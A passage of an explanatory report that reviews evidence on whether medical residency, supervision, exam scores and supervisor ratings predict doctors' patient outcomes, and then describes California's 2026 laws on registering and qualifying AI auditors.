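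Selection is the larger problem. The best programmes attract the most talented applicants, who might have become good obstetricians anywhere. Asch and colleagues tried to check this with scores from medical licensing exams, which doctors typically take around the start of residency. Complete scores were available for 74% of the doctors, and adjusting for them left the rankings largely unchanged. This weakens the selection explanation but doesn't rule it out, since programmes also use interviews and references, which may capture qualities the exams miss. Graduates of good programmes may also have found jobs at good hospitals. These possibilities matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to get the same results by copying the training, though, as Asch points out, they need not matter to a patient who only wants a good doctor.

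Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010), in *Returns to Physician Human Capital*, studied a natural experiment at a veterans' hospital that assigned nearly 30,000 patients at random to teams from two residency programmes. Random assignment kept differences between patients from biasing the comparison. One programme belonged to a top medical school and the other to a lower-ranked one, but both used the same wards, nurses, laboratories and specialist consultants. Stays under the higher-ranked programme cost 10% less, and up to 25% less for complicated conditions, mainly because the other teams ordered more tests and took longer to order them. Deaths and readmissions did not differ.

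The patients were randomized, but the doctors in the two programmes still differed. About 30% of the higher-ranked programme's residents came from top-ten medical schools, against 3% of the other's, and the two groups had different supervisors. J-PAL's *Returns to Physician Human Capital in the United States* therefore leaves open whether other doctors could learn to work as efficiently. The study also measured care only during residency, so it can't show whether the difference lasted.

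Chen and colleagues looked at later practice in a 2014 study of 2,851 family doctors and general internists who treated nearly 492,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They compared doctors who had trained in regions where Medicare spends a lot with those who had trained where it spends little. The Hospitalist's *Physician Spending Habits During Residency Training Can Persist for Years* gives the results according to where the doctors now worked:

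| Region of practice | Extra annual spending per patient by doctors trained in high-spending regions |
|---|---|
| High-spending | $1,926 |
| Average | $897 |
| Low-spending | no difference |

The overall spending gap between doctors who trained in the highest- and lowest-spending regions was about 7%. It was 29% among doctors in their first seven years of practice, and there was no gap among those with 16 years or more. The habits of residency may wear off, but the study used claims from a single year, 2011, so its older doctors had also trained in an earlier period, when regional habits may have been different.

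Doctors also had some choice over where they trained and worked. According to the American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns*, nearly 70% of doctors who trained in high-cost regions stayed in such regions. Doctors trained in higher-spending regions were also more likely to be general internists or to have gone to medical school abroad. Someone who prefers to order many tests might choose a region where that is common. At Chan's hospital, trainees who spent more had better outcomes, so high spending does not necessarily mean bad care.

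The workplace can also undo what training taught. In *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020) studied 2,714 internists who moved to a new region after residency. A decade later, their ability to practise conservatively when appropriate had declined more in regions that used health care more intensively.

If a training site does have a lasting effect on its trainees, that effect may not come from individual supervisors. Chan found that a trainee's recent work with a high-spending supervisor did not predict the trainee's own spending. Epstein and Nicholson, in *The Formation and Evolution of Physician Treatment Styles*, found that caesarean rates varied two to three times as much between obstetricians in the same market as between markets, and that residency programmes explained only a small part of the variation.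 This doesn't contradict Asch's result, which concerned complications rather than caesarean rates, but it does suggest that training affects some kinds of decision more than others.

Chan's comparison of wards may be the most useful finding for a new profession. During residency, trainees' spending converged in cardiology and oncology, but the same trainees' spending did not converge in general medicine. Chan tentatively attributes the difference to cardiology and oncology having more explicit knowledge about what to do. AI evaluation currently looks more like general medicine in this respect, so a long apprenticeship might make evaluators more experienced without bringing their judgments closer together.

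### Closer supervision

*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a nine-month randomized trial at Massachusetts General Hospital that tested whether closer supervision of trainees prevents mistakes. Twenty-two attending physicians each worked under two arrangements. In one, they joined the residents' work rounds, the daily review of patients already admitted. In the other, they stayed away from these rounds but remained available. The analysis covered 1,259 patients.

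Medical errors occurred at a rate of 91.1 per 1,000 patient-days with the attending present and 107.6 without. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and Medical Xpress' *Direct supervision by attendings doesn't reduce medical errors* (2018) treated it as evidence of no effect. That reading is too strong, because a rough 95% interval calculated from the p-value runs from 39% fewer errors to 9% more. A trial of this precision could reliably detect a reduction of about a third but would usually miss the 15% reduction the researchers observed. A reduction of that size would be well worth having.

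When an attending physician was present, interns spoke less on rounds, and both interns and residents felt less autonomous. The attending physicians, however, thought that care was better when they were there. Kulkarni, in *No reduction in medical errors with increased direct supervision of resident teams*, concludes that it is still unclear how much direct supervision is needed. Ciarkowski adds that the trial took place at a single hospital whose programme emphasizes autonomy. Its residents may have been unusually good at working alone, and a programme that gives trainees less practice at it might get a different result.

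Both arrangements in the trial were fairly safe because an attending physician was always available, so the trial did not test leaving residents without backup. The trial was also too short, at nine months, to show whether residents who had more freedom became better doctors.

Every July, the most experienced residents leave American hospitals and beginners arrive. This changeover provides a cruder test, since patients should do worse if inexperience is dangerous. *Impact of Starting an Emergency Medicine Residency Program on Overall Mortality Rate* summarizes twelve studies of the changeover, eight of which found no statistically significant change. But supervisors may watch more closely in July, which could prevent harm that inexperience would otherwise cause. The studies therefore show how well the whole system copes with beginners and can't isolate the effect of supervision.

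Reviews of the wider research have a similar limitation. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues, 2012) covered 97 studies, most of them observational. In 34 of the 43 that compared residents with senior doctors, patients mostly had similar outcomes, provided that the hospital arranged dedicated supervision and extra operating time. This supports supervised practice as a safe way to learn, but it can't show how much supervision is enough, especially as senior doctors often take the hardest patients, which makes residents look better by comparison.

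### Surgeons at the end of training

Brian George and colleagues measured how ready surgical residents were by asking supervisors to rate them immediately after operations. At 14 US general surgery programmes, 444 attending surgeons rated 536 residents on 10,130 procedures. They gave one rating for performance and another for how much help they had provided. Between the first and last years of training, the share of core procedures on which residents performed at a "practice ready" level or better rose from 12.3% to 77.1%.

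How often residents were rated competent near the end of training depended on the operation. MDedge's *Study identifies gaps in surgical trainees' readiness* reports that in the last six months of training, supervisors rated residents competent in 96% of appendectomies but only 71% of partial colectomies (removal of part of the large bowel). For core procedures outside the five most common, the figure was 74%. After adjusting for strict raters and difficult patients, George and colleagues estimated that a typical resident in the last week of training had a 90.5% chance of being rated competent at an average core procedure on an average patient. For the more difficult core procedures, the chance was below 80%.

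Averages like these don't show how competence varies between residents. An 84% rate of competent performance could mean that every resident occasionally has trouble, or that one in six is never competent. Thelen and colleagues later estimated readiness for individual final-year residents. Nearly all of those with ratings had at least a 90% chance of being judged ready to perform an appendectomy alone, but only a small minority did for partial colectomy. Some of the uncertainty comes from having few ratings for the less common operations, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the resident was incompetent.

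Supervisors seldom tested their predictions that residents could operate alone. In the final six months, they judged residents competent in 84% of cases involving the five most common core procedures, but let them operate under supervision without help in just 33%. In the rest, the surgeon gave at least some help, so a "practice ready" rating was often a guess about how the resident would have managed alone. Lazar and colleagues cite a more recent study of cancer surgery with a similar pattern, in which trainees who performed at a practice-ready level or better received the lowest level of supervision in less than a quarter of cases.

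This may be a sensible precaution for the current patient, but it postpones the risk. If a surgeon first operates without help after qualifying, no supervisor is responsible for noticing that something has gone wrong. George and colleagues considered it unknown whether residents get enough autonomy to prepare them for the full range of independent practice. Their study had no data on how the graduates' later patients fared.

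Surveys are weaker evidence, because older surgeons have long complained about younger ones. Lazar and colleagues describe a survey in which 90% of younger surgeons said they had been prepared for practice, while senior surgeons thought more than half of their younger colleagues had not been. Nearly 60% of the younger group had done a fellowship (further specialist training after residency), and a fifth of those said they did it partly because they felt unprepared.

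### Advancing when ready

A fixed five-year surgical residency suits some people better than others. Suppose three residents need 30, 50 and 80 partial colectomies to reach the required standard, and their programme offers each of them 50. The first does 20 more than she needs, the second reaches the standard on schedule, and the third qualifies before he is ready. Time-variable training would let the first move on early and keep the third for longer.

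The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, introduced EPAs in July 2023 as a step towards competency-based assessment. Lazar and colleagues think the board still has to find out how well this works. Some smaller pilots have gone further by letting trainees advance when they are competent rather than on a fixed date. *Education in Pediatrics Across the Continuum*, a pilot at four US medical schools, let small groups of students begin paediatric residency at the same university once they had shown competence in a set of activities. The University of Toronto began a competency-based programme in orthopaedic surgery in 2009 that allowed residents to finish in less than the usual five years.

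These pilots showed that trainees become ready at different times and that a committed university can accommodate those differences. The pilots were far too small to show whether patients benefited, and their participants may not have been typical.

Hospitals also depend on residents to staff the wards. Chan's hospital arranged its schedules a year in advance, so a resident who leaves in March creates a gap. Programmes might be tempted to keep a competent resident because the rota needs her, or to release a weak one because funding for his post has run out. Repeated reviews also carry the same risk as exam retakes. A minimum period of training gives some protection against this, and against certifying someone who has done well only on a run of easy cases.

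### Skills after qualification

Even a correct decision that someone is ready can go out of date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, who used cameras to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspected growths on the screen, but the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

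Budzyń and colleagues compared only the unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after the change. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They may have come to rely on the system and searched less carefully without it. If so, their certificates would still have accurately described their earlier ability, but not their performance with the AI switched off. AI evaluators who let a model read their test logs could run a similar risk.

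The study can't establish that this is what happened. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the original unaided rate. Unless the AI made detection worse, that suggests something besides lost skill had also changed. With only three months of follow-up, the study also can't show whether a real decline would have continued or whether a few weeks of practice without AI would have reversed it.

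## Whether exam scores and supervisor ratings predict patient outcomes

Patients care about a doctor's certificate because they expect it to mean better treatment. To find out whether it does, researchers link doctors' exam and training results to records of their patients' later outcomes. These studies provide evidence for the extrapolation step of Kane's validity argument.

Most new specialists in the United States finish training with both an exam score and milestone ratings, which makes the country a good place to compare the two as predictors of patient outcomes. Milestone ratings are periodic ratings of a resident's progress on scales that describe each level. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) has required programmes to report them since 2013. They cover six broad competencies, including medical knowledge, patient care and professionalism, and on most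 of the scales, level 4 out of 5 means ready for unsupervised practice. The ratings draw on months of supervised work, so if watching trainees is the best way to judge them, the ratings should predict patient outcomes at least as well as a written exam does.

### Exam scores and ratings for the same doctors

In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) directly compared exam scores with supervisor ratings. They studied 455,120 hospitalizations of Medicare patients, whose median age was 79, treated by 6,898 hospitalists (doctors who specialize in treating hospital inpatients) who finished training between 2016 and 2018. The exam was the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) written certification exam. The analysis adjusted for patients' characteristics and doctors' experience. It also compared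 doctors within the same hospital, so the result can't simply reflect good hospitals hiring people with high scores.

Within seven days of admission, 3.5% of patients died. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had 8.0% lower mortality and 9.3% fewer seven-day readmissions than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Milestone ratings were not associated with any outcome, including the rating for medical knowledge, the competency closest to what the exam tests. Mortality was 2.7% higher among patients of doctors with high overall ratings than among patients of those with low ratings, but this difference was well within the margin of error.

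The difference in deaths linked to exam scores is small for one doctor but large for a health system. An 8% reduction from 3.5% is about 0.28 percentage points, or one fewer death per roughly 360 hospitalizations, and the average doctor in the study had only 66. If the bottom quarter of doctors handled a quarter of the hospitalizations, and whatever the exam measures caused the whole difference, about 320 more of their patients would have survived the first week under doctors from the top quarter.

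After 30 days the absolute difference in mortality was about 0.31 points, almost the same as after a week, so high scorers' patients do not seem to have simply died a few days later. The relative reduction was smaller, at 3.5%, because more patients (8.8%) had died by then. The difference in readmissions was no longer detectable at 30 days.

The study may have found no association for milestone ratings because it had too little data to detect one. The 95% interval runs from 5.2% lower mortality to 10.6% higher, which excludes a benefit as large as the exam's 8% but not a smaller one. The gap between the two estimates is 10.7 percentage points, plus or minus about 9 if they are treated as independent. The exam was therefore probably the better predictor, but by an uncertain margin.

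ABIM charges doctors to take this exam, and four of the study's six authors worked there. In its release *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), ABIM described "a straight line" from good exam performance to good patient outcomes. That is too strong for an observational study, since doctors who score well may also be more conscientious, which would help their patients regardless of how much the doctors knew. In the same release, Gray argued that a good standardized exam can give more meaningful feedback than evaluators' subjective judgments. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers still thought milestone ratings might help the people who run training programmes. That December, JAMA, which had published the study, printed correspondence about it from Brateanu, Auron and colleagues, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Ratings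 and Certification Examination Scores* (2024), with a reply from Gray and Landon.

### Licensing scores and deaths in hospital

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, compared doctors' scores on the US licensing exams with in-hospital deaths among 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania. The patients had one of five serious conditions, such as heart failure or stroke, and were treated by 1,744 physicians at 170 hospitals. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's combined score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average top-quarter doctor's patients would have about 15% lower odds of dying than the average bottom-quarter doctor's. The uncertainty range includes the 8% that Gray and colleagues found.

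Part of the association may reflect where high scorers work, because the model adjusted for differences between hospitals but did not restrict the comparison to doctors at the same one. But the data included only doctors who had passed the exams, which probably lowers the estimate. Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the exams, did the study. They reused data from an earlier study by Norcini and colleagues that had found a 5.5% reduction, so the two results are not independent.

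Abulela and colleagues estimated that about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death lay between physicians and 12% between hospitals. The 5% between physicians implies that patients of a doctor one standard deviation better than average have roughly 35% lower odds of dying. A licensing score one standard deviation higher is associated with only 6% lower odds, so the scores account for about 2% of the variation between doctors. Some of the rest must come from differences between patients that the model missed, but much of it could come from skills that the exams do not measure.

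### Surgeons and complications

Studies conflict on whether supervisors' ratings of surgical trainees predict patient outcomes, as Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) note in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*. One would expect these ratings to predict outcomes better in surgery than in other fields, because an attending surgeon stands beside the trainee and can see mistakes as they happen.

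Kendrick and colleagues (2023) compared the final-year milestone ratings of 701 general surgery residents with the outcomes of 12,400 operations they performed on Medicare patients in their first two years of practice. Complications followed 23% of operations by surgeons rated proficient and 22% of those by surgeons rated not yet proficient, and 5% of patients died in both groups. Ratings of technical performance did not predict outcomes any better. The study would probably have detected a large difference in complications. For deaths, the 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.88 to 1.30, so the study could easily have missed an 8% difference in mortality like the one for ABIM's exam.

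Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, did find an association between ratings and patient outcomes. They studied endovascular repair of aortic aneurysms, in which a surgeon passes a graft through an artery to line a dangerously widened part of the aorta. An expert panel chose the 15 of 31 vascular surgery milestones most likely to matter for this operation. The researchers then linked ratings from six months before graduation to 4,213 repairs by 327 surgeons. Major complications followed 9.5% of repairs.

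The association depended on how generously a surgeon's training programme rated its residents:

| Programme's average rating | Odds ratio for major complications, per extra point on a surgeon's rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.65 to 1.29 |
| 4.25 | 1.24 | 0.77 to 2.00 |

Only the first row is statistically significant, and about three quarters of the programmes had averages of 3.77 or higher, so in a typical programme a surgeon's rating predicted little or nothing. A full point is also a big difference between residents in the same programme, equal to about three standard deviations. In the first row, a difference of one standard deviation would correspond to about 21% lower odds.

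Smith and colleagues suggest that programmes with low average ratings may be more wary of grade inflation and use more of the scale. That is plausible, but chance is hard to rule out, because the interval for the interaction between the surgeon's rating and the programme's average came close to including no effect. The registry also covered only about 40% of the graduates, and half of those had performed eight repairs or fewer. An average surgeon with eight repairs has a 45% chance of no major complications.

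The competing interests here are similar to those in the ABIM study. ACGME's *Study Shows Correlation Between Milestone Ratings and Patient Outcomes* (2024) lists a board member, a staff scientist and a former senior officer of ACGME among the authors.

*The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes* (Wirtalla, Finn and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to try to predict death or serious complications among the patients of 278 general surgeons in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. The models used 120 measures based on the surgeons' ratings from their last two years of residency. The most useful ratings came from 12 to 18 months before graduation. On one patient care milestone, for instance, surgeons whose patients later had worse outcomes had averaged 2.86, against 3.04 for the others (p = 0.011). By the final assessment, the ratings no longer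 distinguished well between residents.

With 120 measures, about six would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none had any predictive value. The method reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, so the specific milestones need testing on a new group of surgeons. The loss of contrast in the final ratings is a more reliable finding because it does not depend on prediction.

Smith and colleagues give several reasons why their result differs from Kendrick and colleagues' result. Vascular surgery's milestones describe particular skills in more detail, the registry recorded complications specific to the operation, and their analysis separated a surgeon's rating from the programme's average. The registry may be the most important reason, because Medicare claims are made for billing and can miss clinical details. Nobody can tell how much each reason contributes without a study that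 applies both methods to the same surgeons.

Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) provide the best evidence that watching surgeons operate helps predict patient outcomes, in a study that Smith and colleagues call a landmark. Twenty weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of one gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated the skill in each video without knowing who was operating. Complication rates were 14.5% for the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Each quarter contained only five surgeons, and surgeons chose which video to send. Still, the difference is far larger than any exam study has found. The raters had watched an operation closely and did not have to work with the surgeon afterward.

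### Complaints and patients' opinions

Canada's licensing exams allow a comparison between an OSCE and a written exam. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the country's 20-case OSCE between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against 17.1% of the doctors.

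The OSCE produced three scores, and only the communication score predicted complaints. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. The score for taking histories and examining patients was not related to complaints, even those about quality of care. The problem-solving score, which came from short written answers after each case, was not related to complaints either.

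The best predictor was a set of key-features problems in the separate written exam. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on these problems had 51% more upheld complaints overall and 77% more about quality of care. The same gap on the multiple-choice questions was associated with 25% more upheld complaints overall. Tamblyn and colleagues attribute the stronger result for key-features problems to their focus on critical decisions.

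Low reliability, which usually weakens prediction, can't explain why the history and examination score failed as a predictor. Its reliability averaged 0.66, compared with 0.41 for communication, which examiners assessed in only three or four cases. The checklists may have been the problem. Tamblyn and colleagues recommend choosing OSCE items the way key-features writers do, which would reward critical findings. This fits evidence that checklists can penalize experts for asking fewer questions.

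Communication scores were still a poor way to identify which doctors would have complaints upheld against them. The quarter of doctors with the lowest scores accounted for 34% of upheld complaints, so about two thirds came from everyone else. Complaints also measure something different from harm. None of the 696 upheld complaints led to immediate loss of a licence, and about 10% led to recommendations for counselling, training or discipline. The researchers could not adjust for how many patients each doctor saw. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the exams, helped fund the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it.

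Milestone ratings predict patient complaints better than they predict deaths. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, followed 9,340 doctors through their first year after training. They compared each doctor's lowest rating for professionalism or communication with a score based on the number and severity of patient complaints. Of the doctors rated 2.5 or lower, 4.7% had a high complaint score, compared with 2.9% of those who met the target of 4 and 1.6% of those above it. After adjustment, the odds of being in a worse complaint category were about 20% higher for doctors below the target. But 124 of the 316 doctors with high complaint scores had met or exceeded the target.

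Chen, Mylod and colleagues studied whether patients were happier with doctors who had higher communication ratings. They used 87,885 survey responses about 1,349 new doctors, most of them in family medicine. Patients gave the best possible overall score in 83.2% of responses about doctors with higher ratings and 79.7% of those about doctors with lower ratings. The doctors were drawn from more than 51,000 graduates, most of whom worked at places that did not use the survey company, so the sample may not represent new doctors in general.

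These results suggest that supervisors notice how trainees treat people. Patients' judgments are easier to predict than mortality because supervisors are judging the same behaviour.

### Testing doctors again after certification

A certificate becomes weaker evidence of a doctor's ability as the years pass, so ABIM requires continuing assessment. Doctors can take a long exam every ten years or the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which has up to 30 open-book questions each quarter. Those who choose the quarterly questions get feedback after every answer and a pass or fail result after five years. Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM: Most internal medicine docs choosing newer certification option over 10-year exam* reports that, by the board's count, 80% of its certified doctors choose the quarterly questions.

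ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) describes a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who joined this programme in 2022 or 2023 and over 260,000 hospitalizations of their Medicare patients. The study again compared doctors at the same hospital. Doctors scoring in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths within seven days per 1,000 hospitalizations than those in the bottom quarter, or about 8% fewer. They also had 3.1 fewer readmissions.

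Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* criticizes the study because the patients were treated in the two years before the doctors took the assessment, the doctors had volunteered for it, and three of the study's four authors worked for ABIM. It adds that other reasonable analyses of the data might give a different answer. It also calls it implausible that a hospitalist's test score could affect deaths so much when specialists treat most of the sickest patients.

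The timing objection defeats any claim that taking the assessment improves care, since questions answered in 2022 can't have improved treatment given in 2021. It matters less to whether scores identify better doctors, because the score and the care could both reflect knowledge a doctor already had. Sensible Medicine goes too far in calling the difference "pure noise", given that Gray and colleagues found a similar relative reduction with a different exam. But the same board produced both results, and the interval for this difference runs from 0.5 to 7.7 fewer deaths per 1,000, so an independent team should repeat the analysis.

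The two middle quarters did almost as well as the top one, with 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter. If that pattern is real, the assessment can help identify weak doctors but is of little use for identifying excellent ones. This suits a pass-or-fail certificate, although a board is unlikely to fail a quarter of its members.

Many doctors doubt that repeated testing is worthwhile. In a survey of 1,700 members of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, reported by MDedge, 64% supported initial certification by ABIM, but three quarters said recertification did not improve their knowledge of clinical practice. Sensible Medicine proposes a randomized trial comparing testing with ordinary continuing education. Such a trial could show whether testing helps patients, which comparisons of high and low scorers cannot do.

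### Comparing the results

The table uses each study's own comparison, so the sizes of the differences are not directly comparable.

| Study | Assessment | Doctors | Outcome | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Written certification exam, top v bottom quarter | 6,898 | Death within 7 days | 8.0% lower (3.1 to 13.0) |
| Gray and colleagues | Milestone ratings, high v low | 6,898 | Death within 7 days | 2.7% higher (5.2 lower to 10.6 higher) |
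| Abulela and colleagues | Licensing exams, per standard deviation | 1,744 | Death in hospital | Odds 6% lower (1 to 11) |
| ABIM | Continuing assessment, top v bottom quarter | Over 4,000 | Death within 7 days | 4.1 fewer per 1,000 (0.5 to 7.7) |
| Kendrick and colleagues | Milestone ratings, proficient v not yet | 701 | Any complication | Relative risk 0.97 (0.88 to 1.08) |
| Smith and colleagues | Milestone ratings, per point, in programmes averaging 4.00 | 327 | Major complications | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.65 to 1.29) |
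| Birkmeyer and colleagues | Peer ratings of a video, top v bottom quarter | 20 | Complications | 5.2% v 14.5% |
| Tamblyn and colleagues | OSCE communication, 2 standard deviations lower | 3,424 | Upheld complaints | 38% more (18 to 61) |
| Tamblyn and colleagues | OSCE history and examination, 2 standard deviations lower | 3,424 | Upheld complaints | 2% fewer (17 fewer to 16 more) |
| Tamblyn and colleagues | Key-features problems, 2 standard deviations lower | 3,424 | Upheld complaints | 51% more (25 to 84) |
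| Han and colleagues | Professionalism and communication ratings, 3.0–3.5 v 4.0 | 9,340 | Worse complaint category | Odds ratio 1.2 (1.1 to 1.3) |

### Why supervisors' ratings predict so little

Supervisors tend to rate generously, but this need not make their ratings worse at predicting outcomes. If every supervisor added half a point, the order of residents would stay the same. Ratings become less predictive when supervisors move weak residents up to the target and leave the strong ones where they are. Chen and colleagues suggest that some programme directors may mistake level 4, a recommended goal, for a graduation requirement. That would explain why Wirtalla and colleagues found so little contrast in the final ratings.

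Gray and colleagues used milestone ratings from the end of residency, when they are probably least informative. But leniency at graduation can't fully explain the lack of association, because Kendrick and colleagues used ratings from six months earlier and also found none.

Programmes may also rate residents by different standards. A resident whom one programme rates 3.5 might get 4.5 elsewhere, and two equally good doctors would then look very different in a national analysis. In the data that Smith and colleagues used, programme averages varied about as much as individual residents did around those averages. Yet separating these two kinds of variation produced a clear association between ratings and patient outcomes only in programmes with low averages, so different standards are not the whole explanation. Correcting for programme averages may also discard useful information, because graduates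 of some programmes have fewer complications than graduates of others.

Another explanation is that one doctor has little influence on whether a patient lives. This would help explain why the differences for exam scores are small and why surgical studies with only a few cases per surgeon give unstable results. It can't explain why Gray and colleagues found an association for exam scores but not for ratings, because both were compared with deaths among the same patients.

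Prejudice may also make the ratings less predictive. ABIM's *U.S.-Born Black Medical Residents Continue to Face Bias in Medical Education* (2023) reports that bias in ratings of residents' medical knowledge fell substantially after programmes adopted milestones, but bias against US-born Black residents persisted. A rating lowered for reasons unrelated to skill will not match how the doctor's patients fare.

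Ratings might also fail to predict harm because programmes act on them. Suppose a resident gets a low rating for managing emergencies, spends three months on extra supervised shifts, and then does as well as everyone else. The rating was accurate and useful, but an analysis of later outcomes would count it as a failed prediction. None of these studies can show how often this happens.

Milestone ratings give some information about trainees' knowledge. In *The Association of ACGME Milestones With Performance on American Board of Surgery Assessments* (2023), which covers 1,118 vascular surgery trainees, those with higher final-year ratings for medical knowledge were much more likely to pass the board's qualifying exam at the first attempt (odds ratio 4.73). Abdel-Aziz, Barnett and colleagues (2019), in *Additional tools to boost internal medicine residents’ evaluations*, cite a similar correlation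 with ABIM's exam, though they doubt that the ratings can detect critical deficiencies.

Ratings predict exam results and exam results predict deaths, but ratings do not predict deaths. Two modest relationships would produce this pattern. Suppose ratings correlate with exam scores at 0.4, an invented figure, and are related to mortality only through what the exam measures. A high rating would then go with about 3% lower mortality instead of 8%. The interval that Gray and colleagues reported for milestone ratings includes 3%. The most likely explanation for the weak results is therefore that ratings contain a little relevant information, but generous marking and local standards obscure it so much that even a study of nearly 7,000 doctors can't detect it.

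### What this means for certifying judgment

Observation does not appear to be the only way to certify clinical judgment. A written exam can apparently capture part of it, especially when the questions concentrate on decisions that doctors often get wrong. ABIM's written exam predicted deaths, and the Canadian key-features problems predicted complaints better than any part of the OSCE did. The Canadian examiners also scored candidates while watching them take histories and examine patients, but those scores had no relationship with complaints.

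Observation was most useful for skills that candidates cannot show on paper. Examiners had to see candidates talk to patients to judge their communication, and Birkmeyer's raters had to see surgeons operate. Ratings by ten strangers watching a video predicted complications, while routine ratings by supervisors mostly did not. This is a reason to try using more raters, with less personal involvement, before giving up on observation.

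None of these studies shows that an exam can replace supervised practice. The hospitalists in Gray and colleagues' study had all completed residency, and the Canadian doctors went through postgraduate training after the written exam. The results show that scores help distinguish between doctors who have had years of supervised work, but they cannot show how safely someone would practise after passing the exam without that experience.

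## How AI auditors are qualified today

Doctors usually take their certifying exams during or after years of supervised work. AI evaluators have no comparable route, and the organisations that hire them mostly have to judge them by their research records, engineering experience and reputation. Governments have started to write rules for AI auditors, but so far these mostly require organisations to use competent people, without specifying how to check their competence.

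### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that, according to a legal overview on Mondaq, made California the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they conduct a "covered" audit, which assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft described as "effectively super-auditors". The state designates IVOs as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

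SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency decide what counts as expertise. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant employs or engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The law does not specify an exam, degree or minimum experience. Before settling its criteria, the agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It could accept CVs as evidence of expertise or require an applicant's staff to pass a practical test.

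Each IVO must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but need not report how often its conclusions turned out to be right.

AB 1405 is even less demanding about skill. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registering auditor must list any relevant certifications but need not have any. It must ensure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for the work, so auditors judge their own staff. Assessing the team collectively makes sense because few people understand both machine learning and, for example, virology, but it also allows a team to qualify because of one expert who does little of the testing.

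One provision comes close to requiring a validity argument. An auditor that claims its protocols are accurate, reliable or valid must describe the basis for the claim, but the requirement does not apply to auditors that make no such claim.

Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's competence requirement by following their own profession's standards. The exam they passed and the supervised work they did were in accounting. Their professional code requires them to accept only work they can expect to complete competently, so an accounting firm also has to decide for itself whether it knows enough about AI.

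The Government Operations Agency may add its own competence standards later. Until it does, enforcement will depend largely on complaints. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Complaints are an especially poor way to find incompetent evaluators. Patients may notice bad treatment, but a developer has no reason to complain when an evaluator misses a dangerous capability and gives its model a clean report.

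California does not require AI companies to be audited, but a company audited under a recognised standard can use the audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from its model. Much evaluation work also seems to fall outside the definition of a covered audit. For example, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is a measure of what the model can do, not of whether OpenAI's controls satisfy California law. Someone doing similar work might never have to register.

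### Earlier deadlines and a call for licences

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward the agency's deadlines in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*:

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

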